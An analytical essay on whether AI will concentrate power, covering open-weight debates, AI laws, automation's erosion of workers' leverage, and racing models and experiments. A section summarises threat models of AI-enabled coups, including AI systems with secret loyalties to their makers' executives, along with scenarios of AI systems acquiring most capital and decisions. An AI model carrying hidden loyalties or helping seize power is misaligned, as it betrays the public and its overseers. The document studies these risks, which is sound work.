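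The signatories argue that open weights create rivalry among model developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications, which keeps the gains from AI out of "a few hands". Customers can keep control of their data and change suppliers. The signatories admit that nobody can recall a released model and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that closed models can also fail or be stolen, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, to fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid premature restrictions on open models.

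Many of the letter's signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs one, Microsoft and Amazon can rent out the computers, and hundreds of smaller companies would rather adapt a free model than pay for a closed one. The companies with the best closed models had the opposite interest, as The Next Web pointed out in *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* before OpenAI and Google added their names. But those two gave up very little by signing, because the letter contains only requests to the government and no promise by any signatory to publish its own models.

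Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models and rejected the accusation that his company wanted to protect its closed models from competition (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). In the statement Anthropic published, he disputed the claim that openness favours defenders. He wrote that a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise. He wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Such a requirement would burden developers of open models more, because they cannot correct a mistake after release.

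Four days after the letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a more ambitious case in a Wall Street Journal article, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026). He attacked the idea that AI is too dangerous for anything except "an extreme concentration of power" (quoted in Entrepreneur, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Concentrating AI Power in a Few Companies Is ‘Dangerous’*). He explained his reasons at greater length in August, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business, and concludes that safety comes from many people with competing interests being able to check one another.

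The example depends on the lawyers being about equally good, and access to the same model doesn't guarantee that. Someone who can pay for a thousand times as much computing power can have the model search more precedents and prepare more arguments. Zuckerberg relies on this difference elsewhere in the essay when he says that the police and the military will keep ahead of criminals because they can use more compute to get more intelligence out of the same models. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and auction additional capacity, so everyone would have a lawyer but the rich could still afford a much better one.

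Zuckerberg also accepts much of the competition thesis. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he writes, any laboratory that does not let its AI use substantial compute for self-improvement will fall behind. A system running on a fraction of the world's compute might then become more powerful than everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and other companies build enough data centres to stay competitive while committing most of their capacity to what individual users want. The plan does not oblige any company to do this, and a company that fell behind would be tempted to move capacity away from its users.

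Zuckerberg also proposes to share some control. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This gives them some say, although he controls the company and could presumably replace directors who opposed him. He also wants developers to give the US government unfinished versions of new models, so that officials can fix weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets access. That may be sensible, but it gives the state an early advantage over the individuals he wants to empower.

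Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it has less to lose than they do if capable models become cheap. It already reaches billions of people through Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and would be well placed to supply them with personal assistants. On the day of the August essay, it released Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer. Developers were to get its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 through Meta, according to Chan and Ortutay.

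Sam Altman said on a podcast in August that the current fight was between "AI authoritarianism or liberty", News Anyway reported. He thinks fear of losing control over AI could itself concentrate power, because frightened people will give up liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a reference to Amodei. Altman's position was less one-sided by September. In posts quoted in ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026), he named loss of control to AI and too much concentration of power as two ways AI could go very badly. He also welcomed federal safety requirements and independent auditors.

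Altman and Pachocki (2026) set out OpenAI's plan in June in *Built for broad benefit*. They promise to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and want many people, companies and countries to "build, benefit, and hold power". The people promised access are also OpenAI's potential customers, and the company was filing to sell shares to the public at the time, as ThePrint reported. Its most powerful models remain closed, so if the plan succeeded, billions of people would use systems that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI seems aware of this gap between access and control. In April it published principles acknowledging that wider access is not enough and that decisions about AI must involve more people, according to Shubham (2026), in *“AI should not concentrate power in a few hands,” says Sam Altman*.

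Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also write that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". They would like an international organisation that could coordinate the leading projects and slow them down when necessary. So Altman, who heads the company most identified with wide access, doubts that access is enough while developers are racing.

### Checking power with power

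Dean Ball's argument for a balance of power is partly about what makes rules hold. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), he borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for rights that exist only on paper. He writes that the American founders expected officials and institutions to seek power and arranged for them to obstruct one another, rather than trying to remove all concentrations of power. A president who ignores the constitution, for example, faces a legislature that controls the budget and judges he cannot dismiss.

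Applied to AI, this means individuals should have broad control over the tools they use. Ball would limit collective restrictions to a small category of serious risks. He also wants high-stakes actions by AI systems to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, without ending anonymous use in ordinary settings. In a September interview, *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"* (Berruezo, 2026), he mentions redistribution of wealth and changes to liability law as possible ways of preventing concentration. He would also prohibit AI systems from owning property. He thinks AI systems that act independently in the economy are probably inevitable, but that legislators can still decide whether those systems may buy land.

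That distinction is useful for the whole dispute, because a technology may be unavoidable while its owners' rights remain open to choice. Ball has some standing to say so, since he was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI plan, *Winning the Race*. He says he never liked the title and, speaking as a private citizen, that an arms race "benefits nobody".

His view of open models is less clear. Before he joined OpenAI, he agreed with the newsletter Interconnects AI that governments and other centres of power would probably settle on open models within five to ten years, because they would not want to depend on one American company. In July, after joining OpenAI, he warned that a world dominated by open-weight models might end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service (quoted in BuzzMachine's *AI Communism*). The two statements are compatible, because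 he could expect open models to prevail and still dislike the result. But the warning also serves the interests of OpenAI, which sells access to closed models.

People use "balance of power" to mean different things. Zuckerberg uses it to mean an arrangement that favours individuals, who in practice are customers of companies like his, while Ball gives more weight to institutions. Asking who can stop whom, and what they would need to do it, makes the idea testable.

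Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, gives some of the most concrete answers. He worries that AI will become too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. On the government's side, he proposes four limits:

- Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation. A legal panel or the courts might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to recognise legitimate oversight.
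- The government could not use fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, even for law enforcement.
- Agencies could no longer get around privacy protections by buying Americans' data from private companies for bulk analysis.
- Anyone facing adverse government action, such as a lawsuit or a regulatory order, would have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI that the government uses against them.

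The right to AI advice resembles Zuckerberg's example of the lawyer, but it would rest on law instead of a company's generosity. It could also limit the government, because an agency with a secret model would have to give its opponent access to an equally good one or stop using the secret model in that legal case. A judge would still need a way to tell whether two systems were equally capable, which is difficult when one side has more compute.

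The off switch is meant to replace a check that human soldiers now provide by refusing unlawful orders. It would work only if the people commanding the weapons could not disable it. The court would therefore need some control over the hardware or software, not just legal authority.

Amodei wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration to regulate AI companies. Independent testers would examine the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Because this would give officials power over developers, Amodei asks for protections against political favouritism. He also thinks that AI companies need more internal separation of power than most businesses, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant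 to hold the company to its mission.

If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, Amodei would consider investment accounts for everyone, or a basic income paid for by taxes on relevant companies or by higher capital gains taxes. He worries that the economy may become stuck with very fast growth and very high inequality. Acemoglu and Johnson would probably object that these policies let companies decide the direction of the technology. Amodei also proposes wage insurance and tax incentives to keep workers, but these slow job losses without changing what developers build.

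His foreign policy would spread power among a coalition of democracies while concentrating it in that coalition relative to other countries. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries and defend one another. Other states could join by accepting the coalition's standards, including a rejection of AI-powered repression.

### What the laws of 2025 and 2026 change

Most of the new legislation deals with safety and leaves ownership, access and profits unchanged. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 is another transparency law. A safety report gives a regulator information about a developer but not the authority to stop it. Anthropic supported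 all three laws, but Amodei now considers transparency insufficient.

Two parts of California's SB 53 bear on who holds power. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which makes it harder for a company's leaders to act in secret. It also sets up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others. A large cluster would widen access to compute, but the state would first have to pay for it. Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to protect users who express suicidal thoughts. That may prevent serious harm, but it has no obvious effect on the concentration of power.

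The EU's AI Act goes further in some respects. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that European legislators modelled much of it on product safety law. The Act classifies AI systems by use and imposes most duties when a product reaches the market, after the developer has chosen its design. Regulators pay comparatively little attention to who controls the models and infrastructure. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would instead treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, states and businesses, and divide power among all four. This may help show where power has moved, but it could also draw attention away from the companies that own the systems.

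Their criticism of the Act applies more to its product rules than to its prohibitions. The Act bans social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. Those bans limit what a government can do to its citizens, whoever built the software. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses serious risks. This is a real legal check, but it covers only the European market and gives Europeans no control over what a company trains or uses elsewhere.

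The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker. Donald Trump signed it with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Auditors and directors might restrain a chief executive if they can get the facts and are hard to remove. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company can abandon it when it becomes costly. The accord also doesn't spread access to AI or the proceeds from it.

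None of these measures redistributes the profits from AI, so they provide little evidence about whether wide distribution would reduce concentration. No government has yet tried wide distribution at scale.

### Rules and those who refuse them

One objection is that a country's rules don't bind its rivals. If the United States makes its companies share control, pay heavy taxes and wait for permission, China doesn't have to do the same, and the power may move there.

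Within a country, the objection is mostly wrong. Companies have to pay taxes and obey court orders even when they disagree, and data centres are hard to move. The objection is stronger for small countries. Myers West notes that the largest technology firms have more economic power than many nations, and doubts whether any single nation can restrain them. Across borders, governments can sometimes penalize those who refuse. Amodei's coalition would do this by withholding chips, which works as long as its members control the supply.

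The competition thesis is a better argument against unilateral rules on the speed of development than against rules on how a government treats its own people. Zuckerberg thinks that a lead of even two months is very valuable, and that delaying American releases by a month could put that lead at risk. If he is right, mandatory testing and slower development may set back a country whose rivals do neither. But a ban on using purchased data for domestic surveillance does not obviously slow research, nor does court control over police use of drones. A tax on profits might reduce investment somewhat, though a government could design it to fall mainly on unusually large gains.

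Competitive pressure can still weaken rules after legislators have passed them. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. This is some evidence that governments loosen rules when they fear falling behind. But the EU kept its ban on social scoring, and the same legislation banned some AI-generated sexual imagery. The EU mainly delayed duties that make products slower or more expensive to bring to market.

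Written rules can't restrain a government or company strong enough to ignore them unless other people have the means to enforce those rules. Judges depend on officials to carry out their orders, and legislatures restrain the executive by controlling money it needs. Distribution has to leave judges, officials and legislators with real power before anyone tries to override them, which becomes much harder if rulers no longer need soldiers, officials or taxpaying workers.

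## The case that automation removes most people's leverage

Rulers have needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and business owners have needed workers. This dependence gives ordinary people leverage, because they can win concessions by threatening to withhold their labor or taxes. Some researchers think AI could end this dependence by doing the work instead. Power could then concentrate even if no company or country were racing to build AI, and even if nobody had chosen that result.

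### What people can withhold

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give two reasons why states and companies look after ordinary people. People bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten leaders' hold on power by voting or revolting. A government funded by income tax collects more when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to provide schools, roads and reliable courts. Technology companies gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because dissatisfied programmers could take their scarce skills to a competitor.

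Some of this influence is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a product. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have even more influence simply because institutions can't run without them. For example, a government usually avoids mistreating the families of its police officers because the police might stop obeying, and nobody has to organise a protest. People easily overlook this influence because no one has ever lived without it. If it disappeared, a country could keep its elections and constitution and still stop working for its citizens.

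### How the need could disappear

In the United States, wages have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, according to Kulveit and colleagues. People earn money by working, and companies decide what to produce based on what people buy with it. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and, with them, their influence over what companies produce.

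Most people could lose their leverage without anyone planning it. A company that lets AI make its purchasing and investment decisions may do better than one that waits for managers to approve them. It can copy an AI system in minutes, while a new employee needs years of training. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow labour laws for people but not for AI. Students who think a profession will vanish won't train for it, and employers who then can't find skilled people have another reason to automate.

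Drago and Laine describe how this might look inside a large company. Suppose an AI system does a junior analyst's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. Most companies would dislike firing people, so they would first stop hiring beginners. As the systems improved, a recession or a bad quarter would give managers a reason to lay off the remaining junior staff, and later the managers would lose their own jobs. Drago and Laine call the final stage, in which some companies have no employees, the most speculative part of their account.

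A common reply is that people will always want human teachers, nurses and so on. Drago and Laine answer that this demand may remain while the reason to pay for it disappears. Parents may want a human teacher, but a state that earns nothing from educated workers has less reason to fund schools. This argument overlooks that parents in a democracy can vote for schools whether or not schools bring in revenue, so a great deal depends on whether votes keep their force.

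Governments need people for more than revenue. Officials interpret rules, judges apply them, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate much of this work, partly to save money and partly because a machine doesn't take bribes or build a following. Many citizens might welcome the change at first, because crime could fall and public services could improve.

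Drago and Laine compare the resulting state to one that lives on oil revenue, and they suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. They would treat a large shift from taxing people to taxing AI companies as a sign that the state needs its citizens less. But the same shift would happen if a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone a dividend, so the shift alone wouldn't show whether the government was neglecting its citizens or supporting them.

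Even a generous dividend would leave people relying on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that solving the economic problem this way makes it both more important and harder to keep the state accountable.

They also consider an outcome that the debate about concentration usually leaves out, in which most people lose power but no firm, state or individual necessarily gains it. This could happen if AI systems ended up making most decisions about investment, law and administration because people could no longer understand them. In a mild version, people live comfortably without directing anything important. In a severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some can no longer afford necessities.

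### Coups without many participants

Automation could also make a sudden seizure of power easier. Someone who wants to take over a country today has to persuade some soldiers to join in and others to stand aside. The new ruler then needs officials to govern and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these groups can stop cooperating. Davidson and colleagues argue that the need for this cooperation would disappear with AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons research, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

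They identify three conditions that would make a coup more likely:

- AI systems in the government or the army answer to one leader personally, instead of to the law.
- Systems that seem to serve an institution secretly serve someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built them.
- A few people keep the most capable systems to themselves, so that nobody else can match or check them.

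All of this can begin without a plot. A head of state may want obedient systems for ordinary reasons, such as getting policies carried out faster, and only later discover what else those systems make possible. A crisis or a military rival may lead officials to deploy the systems before agreeing on safeguards.

Having several developers would reduce the danger but not remove it, because market competition does little to limit what leaders can do inside their own organisations. A chief executive could still gain control over a company's AI workforce, and a president could still demand personal loyalty from systems that the government had bought from five suppliers.

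Davidson and colleagues want AI systems that refuse to help with coups, independent audits of those systems for hidden loyalties, and a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to take over a country. A system that refused unlawful orders would serve the same purpose as the off switch Amodei proposes for autonomous weapons. Such a system would be hard to design, because in a constitutional crisis each side claims to be acting lawfully, and generals may not want a machine to decide who is right. Still, powerful people have a reason to accept such rules early, while none of them can be sure who would benefit from a coup.

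### How the routes reinforce one another

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the work on coups, thinks focusing only on coups misses much of the danger. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described three routes to extreme concentration: power grabs, economic forces, and damage to people's ability to understand what is happening. She expects the worst outcomes to involve a combination of them.

Money and power already reinforce each other, but Hadshar thinks AI would strengthen the connection by making it much easier to turn money into labour. Today, a billionaire who wants a million people to carry out a project will find that some refuse, others lack the skills, very large organisations become inefficient, and the adult population grows slowly. With AI, the billionaire could buy more compute and run more copies, which would do even work that most people find abhorrent if their owner had trained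 them to.

The owner could use that workforce to influence what the public hears and believes. People who can't tell who controls what are less likely to resist a power grab, and whoever succeeds can direct even more money to themselves. Fast technological change might have a similar effect even without deliberate deception, because voters and legislators would always be debating systems that were already out of date.

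In one of Hadshar's scenarios, the United States still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of large technology companies' AI systems, which favour candidates who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete by offering larger state payments. Voters are getting richer and have little to complain about, but a small group of owners decides the country's foreign policy and investments.

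Hadshar offers this as an illustration. It mainly answers the objection that people would act together to prevent extreme concentration because almost nobody wants it. To do that, they would have to notice what was happening and agree on what it meant. She also says she would expect only moderate concentration if AI never improved beyond its present level.

Her argument also assumes that access will be unequal, because the rich can buy more compute and a few organisations will have the best systems first. A supporter of the distribution thesis could reply that governments can change both.

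### Wealth when machines do the work

Thomas Piketty argued in his 2013 book on capital that, without strong redistribution, wealth becomes more and more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that he was probably wrong about the past but will be right about a fully automated future.

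Capital means everything productive apart from labour, such as tools, buildings and computers. Until now it has needed people to operate it, so each additional unit earns less as owners accumulate more. A carpenter with two hammers, for example, gains little from a third. Labour also becomes scarcer relative to capital, which raises wages. Owners have therefore received a fairly stable 20% to 40% of income in developed countries. But a robot that other robots can operate and repair stays useful however many there are. The owners' share of income could then approach 100%.

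The argument needs several assumptions. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, writes that he kept losing track of its different parts, which include how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Some of the most important assumptions are these:

- Every good and service has a close substitute that machines can make, and capital is abundant. People may still work, and may even earn high wages, but production doesn't require them.
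- Owners who start with more continue to save more or earn higher returns. One reason they might is that many fast-growing companies stay private, out of reach of small investors. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.
- No war or similar shock destroys the largest fortunes, and their owners don't give most of them away.
- People still own the capital, and somebody enforces their property rights.

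One of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* disputed the last assumption in a comment under the essay. He expects AI systems to end up with nearly all the capital, because they will understand new kinds of investment better than human owners do. The heirs of today's billionaires would then lose out along with everyone else.

Even a small difference in returns matters over time. Suppose one owner has 1% of all wealth and earns 8% a year, everyone else earns 5%, and all of them reinvest everything. After *t* years the owner's share is

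0.01 × 1.08^t ÷ (0.01 × 1.08^t + 0.99 × 1.05^t).

This gives about 4% after 50 years and 14% after 100. The owner has half of all wealth after about 163 years.

Trammell and Patel expect returns in an automated economy to be many times higher than today's, so this concentration could take much less than a century. If the owner earned 80% a year and everyone else 50%, the owner's share would reach 14% in about 15 years.

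Automation also increases the share of total income that goes to the owner of such a fortune. An owner with 14% of wealth who earns 8% while everyone else earns 5% receives about 21% of the income from capital. That would be roughly 6% of all income if wages still made up 70% of it, and the full 21% if there were no wages. People without capital would then have no income unless someone gave it to them. About a quarter of Americans now have no wealth or are in debt, according to Trammell and Patel.

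### A tax on capital, and capital that moves

Governments could stop this process with a tax. The table continues the example and leaves out whatever the government does with the revenue.

| Tax on returns from capital | Owner earns after tax | Others earn after tax | Owner's share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 5% | 14% |
| 37.5% for everyone | 5% | 3.1% | 6% |
| 18.75% for the owner only | 6.5% | 5% | 4% |
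| 37.5% for the owner only | 5% | 5% | 1% |

A flat tax slows the concentration because it takes more percentage points from the higher return, but only a tax that falls more heavily on the largest fortune stops it. Trammell and Patel recommend steeply progressive taxes on capital, and especially on large inheritances, since people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they spend themselves. They accept a considerable drawback, since a tax that discourages saving lowers the growth rate in an economy that grows by accumulating machines.

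Automation would also make redistribution easier in one respect. Governments now limit taxes partly because higher taxes might lead people to work less or start fewer companies, and that reason disappears once machines do the work and start the companies.

The owner can avoid a tax by investing somewhere else. If one country taxes the 8% return down to 5% and its neighbour doesn't, the owner can build the next data centre next door and keep earning 8%. This already happens, but slowly. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries who responds to a tax in one by putting all new investment in the other. The untaxed country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the taxed one after around a decade if returns were 5%, and after a year if they were 100%. Automated factories can also go almost anywhere, because they don't need skilled workers nearby.

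Large countries can now punish tax havens without much harm to themselves. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments from America to uncooperative banks. The threat worked because a haven's small population keeps its economy small. If automation removed that limit, the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow all the others combined, and the others could no longer threaten it. Governments could still tax land, which can't be moved abroad, but Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for only about 5% of income, so taxing them wouldn't raise enough.

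Trammell and Patel therefore conclude that a progressive tax on capital would have to be global or nearly global. This supports part of the competition thesis, because governments may each cut taxes on capital to attract investment even if they all prefer high ones. They would be competing to host the machines, so the competition would continue even if nobody were still racing to build better AI.

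### What remains of the other two theses

This argument depends largely on competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and states that keep people in charge to lose ground to those that don't. But ordinary market competition is enough to displace workers, since an insurance company has a reason to replace its staff even if no intelligence explosion is coming and its country has no enemies. So market competition, which normally protects people as customers, could weaken them as workers.

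Automation would also appeal to people who face no competition. A monopolist saves money by replacing employees, and a dictator at peace with every neighbour would still want an army that can't mutiny. Competition mainly affects how fast automation happens. It also removes some alternatives, because a company with thin margins may be unable to afford employees that a monopolist could choose to keep.

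For the distribution thesis, this argument implies that people have to settle who owns, controls and benefits from AI while they can still punish anyone who breaks the agreement. A government could promise everyone an income after automation, but voters who can no longer strike or withhold taxes may then have no way to make it pay. Giving people shares in AI companies now would be safer than promising payments later, but shares are only worth something while courts and police protect them.

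The Intelligence Curse also warns that people's leverage may begin to shrink while they are still designing new institutions. They might not notice in time, because wages don't have to fall steadily. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for years as AI makes workers more productive, then collapse shortly before full automation. While wages were still rising, voters would have their strongest bargaining position but feel the least need to use it.

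The same point affects how to test the other two theses. Broad rules might greatly reduce concentration if a country adopts them early, but do almost nothing if it adopts them late. Evidence from the 2020s, when governments and companies still need people, could make such rules look more effective than they would be after automation.

Drago and Laine hope to postpone the deadline by developing AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. Trammell and Patel think this can't work permanently, because if the economy keeps growing and workers keep a fixed share of it, wages rise without limit, and so does the reward for building machines to replace workers. That seems right over the very long run, but a delay of ten or twenty years may still be possible, and it could be valuable if people used it to secure their rights.

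### Slow adoption, votes and AI for citizens

Many economists and engineers would object that AI will spread much more slowly than this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose control. Drago and Laine themselves list regulation, trade unions, high costs and cautious managers as obstacles, and they expect robots to arrive later than AI for office work. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Trammell and Patel cite, the median estimate for when machines could do all human work was just after 2100. That survey is old for this field, however, and the researchers gave a 25% chance of such machines by 2058.

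Incomplete automation could protect people well, but perhaps only a small group of specialists. If a few necessary tasks still require humans, those tasks limit the whole economy, and the people who can do them become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. Labour's share of income might even rise, but the specialists' leverage would do little for anyone else.

Which jobs are automated first also matters. A government that automated its police and its tax office would need its citizens' cooperation much less, even if most of them still had jobs in care homes or on building sites. Slow adoption across the rest of the economy would then protect their wages more than their political freedom.

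Another reply is that people keep their legal rights when they stop working. Retired people produce little, yet they vote in large numbers, and democratic governments are careful about cutting their pensions. 80,000 Hours notes that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, so many of them already have this protection. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it has shared its oil wealth widely. Trammell and Patel think a democracy could survive full automation if people deliberately preserved it, much as people who no longer do physical work stay fit by going to the gym.

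The example of pensioners is encouraging but limited, because they live among working relatives who expect to retire one day, and human officials carry out the laws that protect them. The balance between institutions that Dean Ball favours would likewise need people who can refuse an order, or AI systems that answer to different people in different branches of government. Keeping human judges and senior officials would probably put a country at little disadvantage against its competitors, but keeping human soldiers, whose refusal matters most in a coup, might put it at a large one.

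Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because many of them could still do serious damage, for example with biological weapons. The critic in the comments replied that such weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a government that feared such attacks would want fewer citizens or would watch them more closely. His reply seems convincing. A democracy that depended on the threat of mass violence would also be a miserable place to live.

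AI might instead help citizens directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that negotiate for people and follow events too fast or complicated for them, along with forecasting tools that warn of trouble early. A delegate could read a thousand-page bill overnight, tell its user what the bill would change, and find other people who share the user's objections. This would weaken Hadshar's third route to concentration if the delegate worked for its user and not for the company that supplied it.

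AI delegates make it easier for people to act together, but they don't give people anything new to withhold. Even a perfectly organised strike achieves nothing if the employer no longer needs the strikers. Delegates would therefore help citizens most while governments and companies still depended on those citizens, who could use that time to win ownership, legal rights and control over how the state uses AI.

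## Whether rivals can hold back

If companies and governments can slow AI development, people have longer to secure ownership and legal rights while others still need their work. The competition thesis implies that companies and governments mostly can't, because whoever slows down loses to a rival who doesn't. Game theorists have worked out some conditions under which this is true. There is also direct evidence from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work.

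### Two teams that know who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out an influential model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

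A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower has to decide whether to overtake by cutting its own precautions:

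1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower wins only with a safety level below *s* − Δ.
2. By winning that way, the follower gets almost *s* − Δ, which is the chance that its own AI works.
3. By letting the leader win, the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and is then worth 1 − *e* to the follower.
4. Overtaking therefore pays if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

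The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, since a disaster would destroy its own prize too. It therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the safety level. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain that, at this level, the second team would gain too little from winning to justify the extra risk.

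Here is the result for a lead of 0.2. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the division of a fixed prize that would produce each level of enmity if the teams cared only about their share.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Winner's and loser's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 100% and 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 67% and 33% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 56% and 44% |

With maximum enmity, the follower would give up every precaution to win, so a leader with a small lead must also give up most of its own to stay ahead. When enmity is low, the follower would rather lose safely than take risks to win.

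Rivals are therefore under less pressure to race if they expect the winner to share the benefits. For this reason, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. If they are right, governments don't have to accept rivalry as fixed, because rules that spread the benefits widely would also reduce the pressure to race. This counts in favour of the distribution thesis.

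But the other team has to believe the promise to share profits, and the loser of a race for a decisive technology may be unable to enforce it, much like citizens who were promised an income after automation. A government that fears conquest would also probably care more about a guarantee against attack than about a third of the profits.

The formula also supports the case for seeking a lead. At maximum enmity, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%. In the formula's terms, Anthropic is asking for a larger Δ when it requests policies that would put American models 12 to 24 months ahead. But some ways of gaining a lead also make the rival more hostile. If a policy doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4.

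### Risk-taking in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round they chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, which the two split if they tied.

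Unsafe choices put the winner's earnings at risk. A player who won or tied after choosing unsafe development in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Choosing it in only half the rounds halved that risk.

The incentives differed greatly between the groups. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a game, two players who always chose safety would earn 59 units each. Two who never chose it could expect about 61 units each in the 10% group but only about 7 in the 90% group. Players in the 90% group still often chose unsafe development.

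Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and neither held up. Players took about as many risks at 90% as at 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. According to their discussion, people took fewer risks in the 60% and 90% groups than in the 10% group, by about a third of a standard deviation, but one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

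The main findings come from exploratory analysis. When the rival had just chosen unsafe development, a player's odds of doing the same were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high. For someone who would otherwise choose either option equally often, that raises the chance of choosing unsafe development from 50% to about 65% to 70%. In the analysis planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

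The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is even weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 34% in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and by 27% in another (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, being further behind was estimated to lower those odds.

The experiment is some evidence that people take risks when their rivals do, even when both would earn more by being cautious. It can't show how much of the risk-taking came from rivalry, because every participant had a rival. It also can't show whether sharing the prize would reduce risk-taking, because the winner took all of it unless the players tied. Running the same game with a 56–44 split of the prize for some pairs would test the prediction in the table directly.

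Real companies have regulators, reputations and years to think, which should make them more careful than the participants. But the participants risked only their own money, while an AI disaster would also harm people outside the company, and a company may give that harm less weight than its own losses.

### When restraint pays

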